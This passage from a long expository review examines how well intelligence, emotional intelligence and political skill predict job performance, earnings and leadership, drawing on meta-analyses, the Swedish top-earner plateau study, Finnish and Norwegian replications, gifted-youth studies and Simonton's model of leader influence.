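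How much emotional intelligence adds to a prediction also depends on which other traits the analysis controls for. Harms and Credé point out that few studies of emotional intelligence and leadership control for both personality and general intelligence. The main meta-analyses of job performance do, which makes them a harder test for a questionnaire about feelings and habits.

### Job performance

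In an earlier meta-analysis, also called *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), Joseph and Newman found that the broad inventories had a corrected correlation of 0.47 with job performance, not far below the old estimate for intelligence. Their data came from 22 studies of 2,593 people. Adding the inventories to an equation that already included intelligence and the Big Five raised the explained variance by 14.2 percentage points, while adding the scored tests raised it by only 0.2.

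*The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues, 2011) pooled 43 studies with 5,795 people and found smaller correlations for the inventories. The gain was 6.8 points for inventories and 0.4 for tests. Both results are puzzling because people's self-descriptions predicted their job performance much better than a direct test of the ability did.

Joseph, Newman and O'Boyle then worked together to find out why. They suspected that the inventories' developers had borrowed items from many established traits. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (Joseph, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined seven: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, general intelligence, tested emotional intelligence, self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) and people's ratings of their own job performance. Together these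 correlated at 0.79 with inventory scores, accounting for 62% of the variance. In this study, the inventories correlated at 0.29 with supervisors' ratings of performance, but with the seven traits held constant, their effect was −0.02, practically nothing.

Joseph and Newman acknowledge that an employer who wants a single questionnaire may still find an inventory useful. But its success in predicting job performance is weak evidence that emotional skill helps people at work, since it can come from measuring confidence and conscientiousness instead.

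The scored tests did better in the same analysis, with a standardised effect of 0.19, close to extraversion's 0.21 and well below conscientiousness's 0.34. A trait can add at most the square of its standardised effect to the explained variance, so the tests added at most 3.6 percentage points, and less if they overlapped with the other traits. These estimates also came from small samples, with as few as 209 people.

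The largest of these meta-analyses, *Emotional Intelligence and Job Performance* (Grobelny, 2021), is more favourable. It summarises 99 studies of employees, with about three times the total sample of earlier reviews.

| Measure of emotional intelligence | Corrected correlation with job performance, O'Boyle and colleagues | Corrected correlation with job performance, Grobelny |
|---|---|---|
| Scored tests | 0.24 | 0.34 |
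| Self-rated ability | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Broad self-report inventories | 0.28 | 0.41 |

These correlations include everything that emotional intelligence shares with personality and general intelligence, so they don't show how much it adds. They also vary with the setting. Grobelny reports an average of 0.45 for Asian samples and 0.27 for European ones. Self-ratings predicted performance best when someone judged the employee's work, but all three measures did about equally well at predicting objective results.

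### Jobs heavy in emotional work

Defenders of emotional intelligence argue that an average over all jobs hides its value in jobs that require people to manage their feelings. Nurses, waiters and complaints clerks, for example, have to stay pleasant or calm whatever they feel, which psychologists call emotional labour. Joseph and Newman report that the scored tests added 1.5 percentage points to the explained variance in such jobs, compared with 0.2 across all jobs. In jobs with little emotional labour, people with higher scores performed worse.

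The gain of 1.5 points is still small, and newer data do not clearly confirm the pattern. Grobelny found that the link between emotional intelligence and performance was among the strongest for bankers and debt collectors, police officers and production workers. It was weakest for physicians and nurses, who often deal with other people's distress, possibly because sensitivity to feelings makes medical staff more vulnerable to burnout. But the strong result for production workers is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional skill matters mainly in emotionally demanding jobs.

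### Leadership and the same-rater problem

Harms and Credé studied the link between emotional intelligence and transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers, act as role models and attend to each person's development. Across 62 samples with 7,145 leaders, they found that the result depended mostly on who did the rating.

| Measure of emotional intelligence | Same source for both scores | Different sources |
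|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Self-report questionnaires | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Scored tests | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Leaders who think well of themselves are likely to report both that they understand people and that they inspire them. If general self-regard accounted for half the variance in each rating, the two ratings would correlate at 0.50 even if the underlying traits were unrelated. Leaders' ratings of their own emotional intelligence correlated at only 0.16 with other people's ratings of it. Leaders who score high on tests of emotional intelligence seem to consider themselves somewhat better leaders, but the people around them seem to notice hardly any difference. The correlation between test scores and other people's ratings of leadership comes from only 441 leaders, so the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.14.

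In the exchange of letters, Dasborough, Ashkanasy and Humphrey reply that even a correlation of 0.12 is statistically significant and that personality traits predict this style of leadership no better. They add that emotional intelligence is held to an unusually strict standard. Its raw correlation with job performance is 0.24, about the same as for tests of acquired knowledge (0.23) and higher than for tests of abstract reasoning (0.14). They also cite later meta-analyses that found a correlation of 0.41 between leaders' emotional intelligence and their followers' performance.

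Their opponents, Harms, Credé and Wood, distrust most of these meta-analyses. They say the 2011 one included many student samples that did not measure job performance, and that some later ones did too little to deal with same-source ratings. They also object to a statistic the defenders rely on, which divides the explained variance among overlapping predictors. If four traits correlate at 0.3 with one another and at 0.2 with an outcome, a fifth score that is simply their average adds no new information, yet this method assigns it the largest share of the explained variance.

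Pooling different questionnaires can also make emotional intelligence look more distinct from personality than it is on any one of them. Suppose one questionnaire mostly measures emotional stability and another mostly measures agreeableness, and that personality accounts for 50% of the variance in each. A researcher who averages their correlations with personality traits before calculating this share will conclude that it is only 32%. This objection applies even to the gains of 7 and 14 percentage points for the broad inventories, which do not depend on the disputed statistic.

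### Political skill

The management researcher Gerald Ferris and his co-workers developed the standard measure of political skill, a questionnaire with 18 items. Ferris, Treadway and colleagues (2007), in *Political Skill in Organizations*, divide the skill into four parts:

- Social astuteness is reading people and situations accurately.
- Interpersonal influence is adapting one's manner to get the response one wants.
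- Networking ability is building useful contacts and alliances.
- Apparent sincerity is seeming honest and free of ulterior motives.

Apparent sincerity matters because persuasion tends to fail when people suspect a hidden motive. It is also difficult to measure by self-report. In a sample item from QIC-WD's *Political Skill*, people say whether they try to be genuine when they communicate, but a sincere person who seems shifty to others would also agree.

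*Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, a meta-analysis by Munyon, Summers and colleagues (2014), found that political skill predicts task performance (how well people do their main tasks), even with intelligence and the Big Five held constant. According to Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018), in *Political Skill*, the meta-analysis found corrected correlations of 0.26 with task performance and 0.38 with helpfulness and cooperation. The correlation with task performance varied so much between studies that its true value seems to range from −0.07 to 0.52 depending on the setting. It tends to be higher in jobs that involve more contact with people.

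Studies of political skill often measure job performance by a supervisor's opinion, which politically skilled employees are good at shaping. Munyon and colleagues found that political skill affects task performance partly through the employee's reputation. Blickle and colleagues describe another study in which supervisors were less likely to see flattery as manipulation when it came from someone with high political skill, and rated such people as more cooperative. Better ratings may therefore reflect better work, a better impression or both. Sales figures depend less on a supervisor's impression, and among car salespeople, those who were both extraverted and politically skilled sold the most cars.

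*Career success implications of political skill* studied 191 employees in many occupations and found that political skill was associated with four of five measures of career success. According to Blickle and colleagues, these included more promotions and greater career satisfaction, and networking ability was the best predictor of total pay. In a separate study, political skill predicted income and rank a year later. These results do not prove that the skill came first, because a senior post also brings contacts and confidence. QIC-WD cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Chen, Jiang and Wu that found a moderate link between political skill and overall career success.

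### How separate social skill is from intelligence

Political skill looks almost independent of measured intelligence. Ferris, Treadway and colleagues (2005), in *Development and Validation of the Political Skill Inventory*, found no correlation between the two, although political skill correlated with emotional intelligence at 0.53. Intelligence correlates with job performance at 0.31 by the revised estimate, and political skill at 0.26. If intelligence and political skill are uncorrelated, considering both would raise the explained variance in job performance from 9.6% to 16.4%. This overstates what social skill adds by itself, because political skill also overlaps with personality.

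The questionnaire may partly explain the lack of a correlation. If people judge their own social skill badly, their ratings could be unrelated to intelligence even if the skill itself depended on it. In *Construct Validation of Political Skill*, Thenhaus (2011) compared the questionnaire with separate measures of interpersonal sensitivity and political behaviour, and found no significant relationship with either. The scales in the study also overlapped so much that a factor analysis produced only one factor, general social effectiveness. However, Blickle and colleagues describe a study in which people who were better at recognising emotions had more political skill and, through it, higher incomes. That would be surprising if the questionnaire measured only self-regard.

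Measures that do not rely on self-description are more closely related to intelligence. Scored tests of emotional intelligence measure abilities in the same family as those measured by other mental tests. The Swedish psychologists' interview scores also rose with the cognitive scores, though the psychologists knew the cognitive scores beforehand. *Emotional Intelligence* suggests that a person first perceives an emotion, then works out what it means, and then manages it. In this model, general intelligence helps mainly with understanding the emotion, while conscientiousness helps with perceiving it and emotional stability with managing it. A clever but anxious manager might therefore understand why a meeting is going wrong and still lose his temper.

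Knowing what other people want is also not enough to influence them. Munyon and colleagues found that networking ability, interpersonal influence and apparent sincerity each predicted task performance, but social astuteness did not. Social astuteness is the part of political skill that most resembles reasoning, so it may be the part that intelligence helps with most.

Intelligence and social skill may also increase each other's value. Blickle and colleagues report an early study in which employees who were high in both performed best and earned the most. A bright employee with little social skill may have good ideas that nobody adopts, and a charming one with poor judgement may persuade colleagues to make mistakes. If the two traits do increase each other's value, an equation that only adds their separate effects will miss some of the benefit of having both.

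Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. Blickle and colleagues note that, despite its name, nobody had studied political skill in this sense among politicians. Silvester and Wyatt (2018), in *Political Effectiveness*, describe the nearest equivalent, a study of candidates in the 2005 British general election. Candidates with better communication skill won a larger share of the vote and achieved a larger swing. But speaking well probably depends partly on verbal ability, so this result does not separate social skill from intelligence either.

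## Whether returns level off among top earners and the most gifted

A correlation fits one straight line to everyone in a sample, so it is a poor guide to the few people at either end. Intelligence could raise most people's incomes and still make no difference among top earners or the very bright. The best-known evidence that its effect levels off comes from top earners in Sweden. The best evidence on very bright people comes from studies that tested children and followed them for decades.

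### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, asked how intelligent the best-paid men in Sweden are. They studied 59,387 Swedish-born men who took the enlistment test at 18 or 19, and averaged each man's wages from age 35 to 45. The men took the test in 1971–77 or 1980–99, when about 94% of each year's men enlisted, according to the paper's account of its sample in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

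Across most of the wage scale, better-paid men had higher intelligence scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one SD above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023). Scores also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

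Keuschnigg and colleagues think that family resources and luck, more than ability, take men to the very top. Their argument about luck draws on a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, people attempt a task many times, and each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people would succeed nearly every time anyway, so this adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people who win early can do just as well, and there are far more of them. The most successful people can therefore be less skilled, on average, than those who are slightly less successful.

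### A modest average and a flat line

An average IQ of 115 may sound low for the top 1% of earners, but it needs no special explanation. By the rule that a group z SDs above the mean in income averages r times z in intelligence, a correlation of 0.4 predicts an average of 116. The same rule predicts that intelligence will keep rising within the top tenth of earners:

| Correlation (r) | Average IQ just above the 90th percentile of income | Average IQ between the 98th and 99th percentiles | Average IQ of the top 1% |
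|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 107 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 113 | 116 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 120 | 124 |

A weaker correlation makes the line less steep and lowers the average at the top. The line is flat only at a correlation of zero, when every group averages 100. A weak linear relation can therefore explain Sweden's modest average at the top but not the plateau.

Ordinary luck can't explain the plateau either. Even if luck accounted for everything in income that intelligence does not, the rule would still predict a rise all the way up. The line would flatten only if luck built on itself, as in Denrell and Liu's model, or if something else mattered more at the top than lower down. Family connections might matter more there because they open the best-paid posts. Ambition or social skill might too, though the study measured neither. This is a serious alternative, because Edin and colleagues found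 that the return to noncognitive ability in Sweden rose most in the top tenth of the wage scale.

The small dip among the top 1% is less certain than the plateau. Each 1% of the sample contains about 594 men, so the difference between two neighbouring groups has a standard error of about 0.8 IQ points, and chance alone could produce a gap of a point or more.

The Swedish test has a ceiling because every man with an IQ above about 126 scores 9. A group with many men at 140 may therefore look no brighter than one with many at 128. But if the true correlation between IQ and earnings were 0.4 and the relation were linear, the ceiling would only reduce the measured rise in average IQ within the top tenth of earners from about 8 points to a little over 7. The economist Marko Terviö also notes that the share of Swedish men scoring 9 stops rising around the 90th percentile of earnings. Above the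 97th percentile the share falls steeply, which a ceiling cannot cause.

### Why a plateau in ability need not be a plateau in returns

Keuschnigg and colleagues started from income and looked back at ability. Someone who wants to know whether extra intelligence pays has to start from ability and look forward to income, and the answers can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 men with an IQ of 100 and 100 men with an IQ of 130, and their incomes are as follows:

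| Income | Men with an IQ of 100 | Men with an IQ of 130 | Average IQ at this income |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 800 | 40 | 101 |
| €80,000 | 100 | 30 | 107 |
| €160,000 | 100 | 30 | 107 |

The brighter men earn €88,000 on average and the others €56,000, and the brighter men are three times as likely to earn €160,000. A researcher would still find a plateau, because average IQ is the same at €80,000 as at €160,000. Intelligence improves men's chances of reaching the two higher income groups, but something else determines which of the two they reach.

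Swedish studies that group people by ability and then compare their earnings have found no such levelling off. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis by Lindqvist and colleagues in which earnings rose most steeply with test scores among the lowest scorers, and at a similar, lower rate in all the other groups. The test's ceiling matters more here, because it prevents the data from showing whether a man with an IQ of 145 earns more than one with an IQ of 130.

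Able people may also prefer other rewards to the highest pay. According to Fortune, Keuschnigg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite academia, which is neither the best paid nor the most prestigious field. Some industries may also pay more than ability can explain. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm used Swedish records of cognitive and noncognitive ability to study finance, where wages had risen far faster than elsewhere. Talent in finance had not improved, either on average or at the top. If some of the top 1% work in industries that pay a premium, their average ability will be closer to that of well-paid people in other fields.

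### Finland and Norway

In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis in Finland and found no plateau. The Finnish army gives conscripts three tests of 40 questions each, on visual patterns, words and arithmetic. Terviö matched the scores of men born between 1962 and 1974 with their earnings at ages 35 to 45. Average ability was roughly constant up to the 40th percentile of earnings, much as in Sweden, and then rose faster and faster up to the top 1%.

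Terviö used both the army's nine-point test score and a finer one that weights the three tests to predict earnings as well as possible. That weighting could exaggerate the link with earnings. But the link had the same shape with both scores, so neither the weighting nor the coarseness of the nine-point score seems to explain that shape.

Terviö also looked at how men's average earnings varied with ability. They rose across the whole range of ability, and the line again became somewhat steeper near the top. This is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't necessarily show that returns increase. Most people are close to the average, so one percentile covers a much larger part of an SD near the top than in the middle. Even a straight-line relation between two normally distributed measures therefore looks steeper near the top when plotted in percentiles. The table compares Terviö's averages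 with what a straight line would predict at a correlation of 0.4.

| Earnings percentile | Average test percentile in Finland | Predicted by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 60 |
| 90th | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 78 |

The predictions are close, so the upper part of the Finnish curve looks much like a linear relation. However, test scores vary less among top earners than a linear model implies. The middle half of scores spans about 1.5 SDs among men in the lower half of earnings but 0.9 SD among the top 1%.

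Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then extended the comparison to Norway, using more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in both countries scored about one SD higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* reports that Norway also uses a nine-point scale, so the Norwegian result is further evidence that a coarse test does not by itself produce a plateau.

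Nobody has established why Sweden looks different. Terviö suggests a few possibilities:

- **Income from a business.** The Swedish study used wages, while the Finnish one added income from self-employment. Business owners can also take much of their reward as dividends or as growth in the value of the firm, and the rules for classifying such income may differ. Leaving out self-employment income made little difference in Finland, however.
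- **Effort on the test.** Swedish men took the test before military service and Finnish men took it during their first weeks. If future top earners in Sweden were less inclined to try, their scores would understate their ability. Terviö has no direct evidence of this.
- **The men included.** The two studies cover partly different birth years. The Swedish sample is also only about 9% of the 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market from 1991 to 2003, because it required 11 years of records around age 40. A similar requirement made little difference in Finland.

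Career stage cannot easily explain the difference between the Finnish result and the main Swedish one, because both cover ages 35 to 45. The blogger persistentruminator suggests otherwise in *IQ & Income*, saying that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers. In the Swedish paper's separate graphs, average ability still seems to rise with pay 20 years into a career, though more slowly above the 90th percentile.

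In each year's data, Statistics Finland replaces all wages in the top 1% with that group's median, so a man earning €200,000 looks the same as one earning €2 million. The Finnish results are therefore good evidence against a plateau starting at the 90th percentile, where the Swedish one begins, but they do not show what happens among the very rich. Two of the three countries show no plateau, so it would be unwise to treat the Swedish result as a general rule.

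### Differences within the top 1%

Studying the most able people requires a test hard enough to tell them apart. If everyone in a gifted class gets full marks, the scores cannot predict who will do best later, and ability will seem to have stopped mattering. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the early 1970s, avoids this by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for students about five years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that a mathematics score of 500 put a 13-year-old in the top 1 in 200, while 700 put one in the top 1 in 10,000. Most tests designed for 13-year-olds would not separate these two groups.

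Lubinski and Benbow, who lead the study, divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of ability into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5% of the population. The differences between quarters were similar among people with the same level of degree from similarly regarded universities. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general public.

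Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, followed 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning before age 13. They compared the share who earned doctorates, including medical and law degrees, with the shares in three studies of the top 1% or so:

| Study | People included | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
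|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study, from about 1920 | 1,528 children with very high IQs | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, from 1960 | 1,005 pupils in the top 1% | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, 1970s | 1,975 children in the top 1% | 28% | 24% |
| SMPY, early 1980s | 380 children in the top 0.01% | 52% | 54% |

Among men, the rate stayed near 28% in three groups recruited over half a century, but was almost twice as high in the far more selective group. The women's figures show how much the returns to intelligence depend on opportunity. Among women in the top 1%, the rate rose from 5% in the Project Talent group to 24% in the first SMPY group.

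SMPY's participants were not a random sample. Schools invited children who had done well on ordinary tests, and families had to agree to an extra exam, which ambitious or well-off parents may have been more likely to do. *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023) explains that Project Talent provides a check, because it tested a stratified random sample of American tenth-graders. Project Talent's brightest boys later earned doctorates at about the same rate as SMPY's, so selection cannot be the main reason for the high rate among bright men.

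Selection also cannot easily explain the differences between quarters of the top 1%, because everyone in that comparison came through the same search. The highest scorers may still have had richer parents or better teaching, or may have gained confidence and offers of help from the score itself. Lubinski and Benbow believe that special educational programmes improve gifted children's chances of exceptional careers, so if the highest scorers received more of this help, it would explain part of their advantage.

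The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Among 259 people with equally extreme scores who were identified by a Duke University search, 37% had a doctorate, compared with 44% in an SMPY group of 320. Both rates are well above 28% but below the 52% and 54% in the earlier follow-up.

These studies provide better evidence about academic success than about money or power. In the 2006 follow-up, Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 SMPY participants with 586 students from leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. The SMPY group were more likely to earn at least $250,000, but the graduate students had chosen fields that rarely pay so well. Nearly half of the SMPY group had also become university teachers, scientists or engineers. If very able people often choose such careers, their scores will predict patents and doctorates better than they predict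 who reaches the top 1% of earners.

In Nature (2016), the psychologist Jonathan Wai said of the most gifted that "these people really do control our society". Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin, for example, passed through a centre for gifted children linked to the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). These examples do not show how likely a gifted child is to become powerful. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* followed 1,650 people in the top 1% of mathematical reasoning for about four decades. By the end, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but the great majority of participants held neither position.

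### Terman's children

The psychologist Lewis Terman began the first large study of this kind in California in the early 1920s. The sample was 856 boys and 672 girls with IQs of about 140 or more, whom researchers followed until 1991 (Cowen 2019, *How your personality traits affect your paycheck*). The John Templeton Foundation notes that Terman included few poor children and almost no non-white ones. He also wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, so some of their success may have been due to him.

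Nobel Prizes are so rare that they provide only weak evidence for a threshold among Terman's children. People who believe in a threshold often point out that none of the children won one, while two boys whom Terman tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. But suppose that one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize, and that children with Terman's minimum score are 100 times as likely to win as the average child. The expected number of winners among 1,528 such children is only 0.15. *Low Base Rates Prevented Terman from Identifying Future Nobelists* (Warne et al., 2019) makes the same point. Terman's study also doesn't show whether the brightest of the children did better than the rest, which a test of the threshold requires.

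### The search for a point where more ability hurts

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether higher intelligence stops helping or becomes harmful above some level. They used four long-running studies whose samples represent broader populations, with 48,558 people in total: the two American youth surveys, the Wisconsin study and the study of people born in Britain in 1970. For each of many outcomes in education, work, health and social life, they compared a straight line with a curve that could level off or turn down.

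Brown and colleagues found that higher ability was associated with better results on most outcomes. Allowing the relationship to curve explained, on average, only 0.1% more of the variance than a straight line did. Larger departures from a straight line generally did not recur in other surveys or in later years of the same survey. The study found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped helping, and no disadvantage to high ability.

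That 0.1% is less decisive than it sounds, because so few people have very high scores. Only about 2% have an IQ above 130. If one SD of intelligence raised an outcome by 0.4 SD up to that point and then had no further effect, even the ideal curve would explain only about 0.08% more of the variance than a straight line. If the plateau started at 120, it would explain about 0.4% more. With an average of 12,000 people per study, researchers should be able to detect a plateau at 120 in an outcome that depends this much on intelligence, but they could miss one at 130.

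SMPY helps fill that gap, because nearly all its participants have IQs above 130 and their scores still predict doctorates and patents. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists several papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". That verdict is reasonable for scientific and academic achievement. For income, there is a good case against a plateau at 120, but much less evidence about people above 130. Leadership may be different, since some researchers have found that people rate the most intelligent leaders as less effective.

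## Whether a leader can be too intelligent for the group

A leader succeeds only if other people listen, whereas earning a doctorate or a patent depends mostly on a person's own work. Researchers measure a leader's success by whether a group comes to see the person as its leader (leader emergence), how effective colleagues think the leader is, and how well the group performs. Intelligence may not help equally with all three. For example, a clever plan can improve a group's results even if the leader who made it annoys everyone, and a confident talker can take over a meeting and steer it to a bad decision.

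### How well intelligence predicts leadership

The standard estimate comes from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), which pooled 151 samples from 96 sources. It found a corrected correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 with a further correction for range restriction. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random would be the better leader about 59% of the time. Judge and colleagues considered the relationship much weaker than researchers had previously thought.

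Some of the studies used intelligence tests, while others asked people how intelligent the leader seemed. These impressions had the stronger correlation with leadership, probably because most people expect a leader to be intelligent and so credit anyone who acts like a leader with brains. For tested intelligence and colleagues' ratings of effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.17, according to Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

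It is less clear whether intelligence improves a group's results more than it improves the leader's ratings. Judge and colleagues found that, across all their samples, intelligence predicted objective and perceived leadership about equally well. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* (2020), which draws on earlier meta-analyses, reports a stronger link when researchers measure success by outcomes such as team performance. The two findings may be compatible, because Judge and colleagues' overall comparison includes studies in which a good impression could have raised ratings of both intelligence and leadership.

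*Being Smart Is Not Enough* also reports that intelligence predicts job success less well for leaders than for other employees. Schmidt and Hunter's high figure for managers and professionals doesn't necessarily contradict this, because many professionals lead nobody and much of a manager's work is technical.

Judge and colleagues also tested the older cognitive resource theory, which holds that a leader's intelligence helps a group only if the leader can think clearly and then gives instructions based on that thinking. The data supported the theory. Intelligence predicted leadership better when leaders were under little stress, and better for directive leaders, who tell people what to do, than for those who let the group decide. The University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) reports Judge's suggestion that the best leaders have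 a vision that motivates others, and that personality or charisma may matter more for this than intelligence.

A correlation can also be low because ratings rise with intelligence up to some point and then fall. A straight line through such data will be nearly flat, even though intelligence matters a great deal at most levels.

### Simonton's model

In a 1985 paper, *Intelligence and personal influence in groups*, Simonton gave a theoretical reason to expect such a peak. He built the argument in four models, each adding one assumption.

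The first model assumes that people accept guidance from anyone better than they are at solving problems. Let z be the number of SDs by which a person's intelligence exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group that scores lower. Influence then equals Φ(z), which is 50% for an average member, 84% at one SD above the average and 98% at two. Influence never falls as intelligence rises, but Simonton notes in *Abstracts 1-199* that beyond an IQ of about 120, more intelligence adds almost nothing.

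The second model also requires that followers understand the leader. A very intelligent leader may propose solutions that are too complicated for the group, use language that is hard to follow, or seem aloof. Simonton assumes that people can understand someone up to about one SD above them. The leader's potential followers are then only those who score between z − 1 and z. Their share of the group is largest, at 38%, when the leader is half an SD above average.

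The third model adds rivals. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas and offer better ones, so Simonton subtracts their share from the share of potential followers:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The table applies this formula to a group with an average IQ of 100 and an SD of 15.

| Leader's IQ | Members who score lower and can follow | Members who score higher | Difference (percentage points) |
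|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 30% | +9 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

Setting the derivative of influence to zero gives 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Influence therefore peaks at z = ½ + ln 2, which is about 1.2 SDs, or 18 points, above the group's average. Simonton's own figure is 119 because the paper uses an IQ scale with an SD of 16. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a leader anywhere from about 14 to 22 points above the average has at least nine-tenths of the maximum influence.

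The best gap depends little on how far above their own level people can understand. If they could follow someone 1.5 SDs above them instead of 1 SD, it would still be 1.2 SDs. It depends more on how much the critics matter. If each critic counts w times as much as a follower, the best gap is ½ + ln(1 + w) SDs, which is 14 IQ points when w is one-half and 24 when w is two. Simonton expected a smaller gap in groups that mainly want social and emotional support, and a larger one in groups that mainly want a task done.

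In the fourth model, the IQ at which influence peaks depends on the group's average IQ. Street gangs and national parliaments differ in average intelligence, so the intelligence of their most influential members should differ too. Simonton puts the leader 8 to 20 points above the group average, depending on the version of the model. The model therefore does not support a universal limit such as Gladwell's 120. In a team of physicists with an average IQ of 130, an 18-point gap would put the ideal leader at 148.

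Simonton's weakest assumption is that very intelligent leaders do not simplify what they say, because simple language would seem condescending to some members and unsophisticated to others. Many clever people do learn to explain things plainly. If they can do so without losing respect, the second model's limit disappears and influence never falls as intelligence rises. People also follow advice they don't understand, as patients do with a doctor they trust.

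### The test on 379 managers

No one tested the model directly for more than 30 years. Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton, then studied 379 middle managers with an average age of 38. Most worked for seven multinational companies in fields such as insurance, food and banking, and the rest were attending executive courses. The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute intelligence test, and a long personality questionnaire. Their average IQ was about 111.

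On average, nearly eight people rated each manager anonymously, mostly subordinates, along with some peers and the manager's boss. The companies' personnel offices supplied the names, so managers could not choose their own raters. The raters reported how often the manager used each of 13 leadership styles. Ten are generally effective, including the transformational styles and a set called instrumental leadership, which covers planning strategy and helping staff past obstacles. The other three, which include avoiding decisions and waiting to act until something goes wrong, are generally ineffective.

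Antonakis and colleagues did not test the subordinates. They assumed an average IQ of about 106, the test publisher's figure for clerical and office workers, and added 18 points to predict a peak at 124. Then they fitted an equation of the form

rating = a + b₁·IQ + b₂·IQ² + other factors

in which a negative b₂ bends the line downwards. The other factors were personality, sex, age, company, country and year. The bend was statistically significant for eight of the ten effective styles, though one of these met only a lenient standard. The average peak was at an IQ of about 120, close enough to 124 for chance to explain the difference.

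Averaged across these eight styles, ratings rose by 0.55 SD per SD of intelligence at an IQ of 106 and fell by 0.61 SD per SD at 128. The decline was significant at the 5% level for the average, but for only three of the eight styles individually. The linear term added only half a percentage point to the explained variance in ratings, and the curved term added a further 3.4 points, so testing only for a straight-line relationship would have made intelligence seem hardly to matter.

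A curve of this kind is symmetrical about its peak, so with a peak at 120, a manager with an IQ of 130 has the same predicted rating as one with an IQ of 110, which is close to the average for managers in the study. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, therefore went too far with the word "ineffective" when it announced that colleagues may see very intelligent managers as "less effective or even ineffective".

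Antonakis and colleagues had also expected very intelligent managers to score higher on the ineffective styles, but found no such pattern. *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders* (Fradera, 2017) concludes that these managers struggled to use good methods but did not adopt bad ones. That fits Simonton's account reasonably well, since a manager who talks over people's heads may fail to inspire them without neglecting them.

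The study had no measure of the group's intelligence, so it could not test whether the peak moves with the group, although the university's statement presents that shift as a finding. The 18-point gap is also less exact than it looks, because it assumes that colleagues differ as much as the whole population does. If people can still follow someone 15 points above them, but the SD within a team is only 12 points, the formula gives a best gap of about 14 points and a peak at 120. With an SD of 10, the gap is 12 points. A fairly wide range of results could therefore have fit the model.

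### Whether the decline is real

Very few managers were beyond the peak. Antonakis and colleagues had intelligence scores for only 171 of the 379, because there was not always time to give the test. Given the average and spread of these scores, about 38 managers would have had IQs above 120 and about ten above 128. The test was in English, although most of the managers worked in countries such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, so some of the differences in scores may reflect how well they knew English.

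Antonakis and colleagues checked whether their result was a fluke. When they removed the one manager who might have distorted the results, the bend became stronger. They got similar results with a method that uses all 379 managers and allows for the missing scores, though this method cannot add information about very intelligent people. They also predicted each manager's ratings from an equation fitted to all the others, and the average error was 11% larger when they left intelligence out. This is evidence that intelligence matters, but it does not show whether the curve falls or levels off.

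A quadratic equation, meaning one with a squared term, is a poor tool for distinguishing a relation that flattens from one that falls, because its curve has to turn somewhere. If the true relation rises and then flattens, the best-fitting quadratic may turn within the range of the data and suggest a fall that isn't there. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that under realistic conditions this method can go wrong every time, even when the true relation is a logarithm, which always rises.

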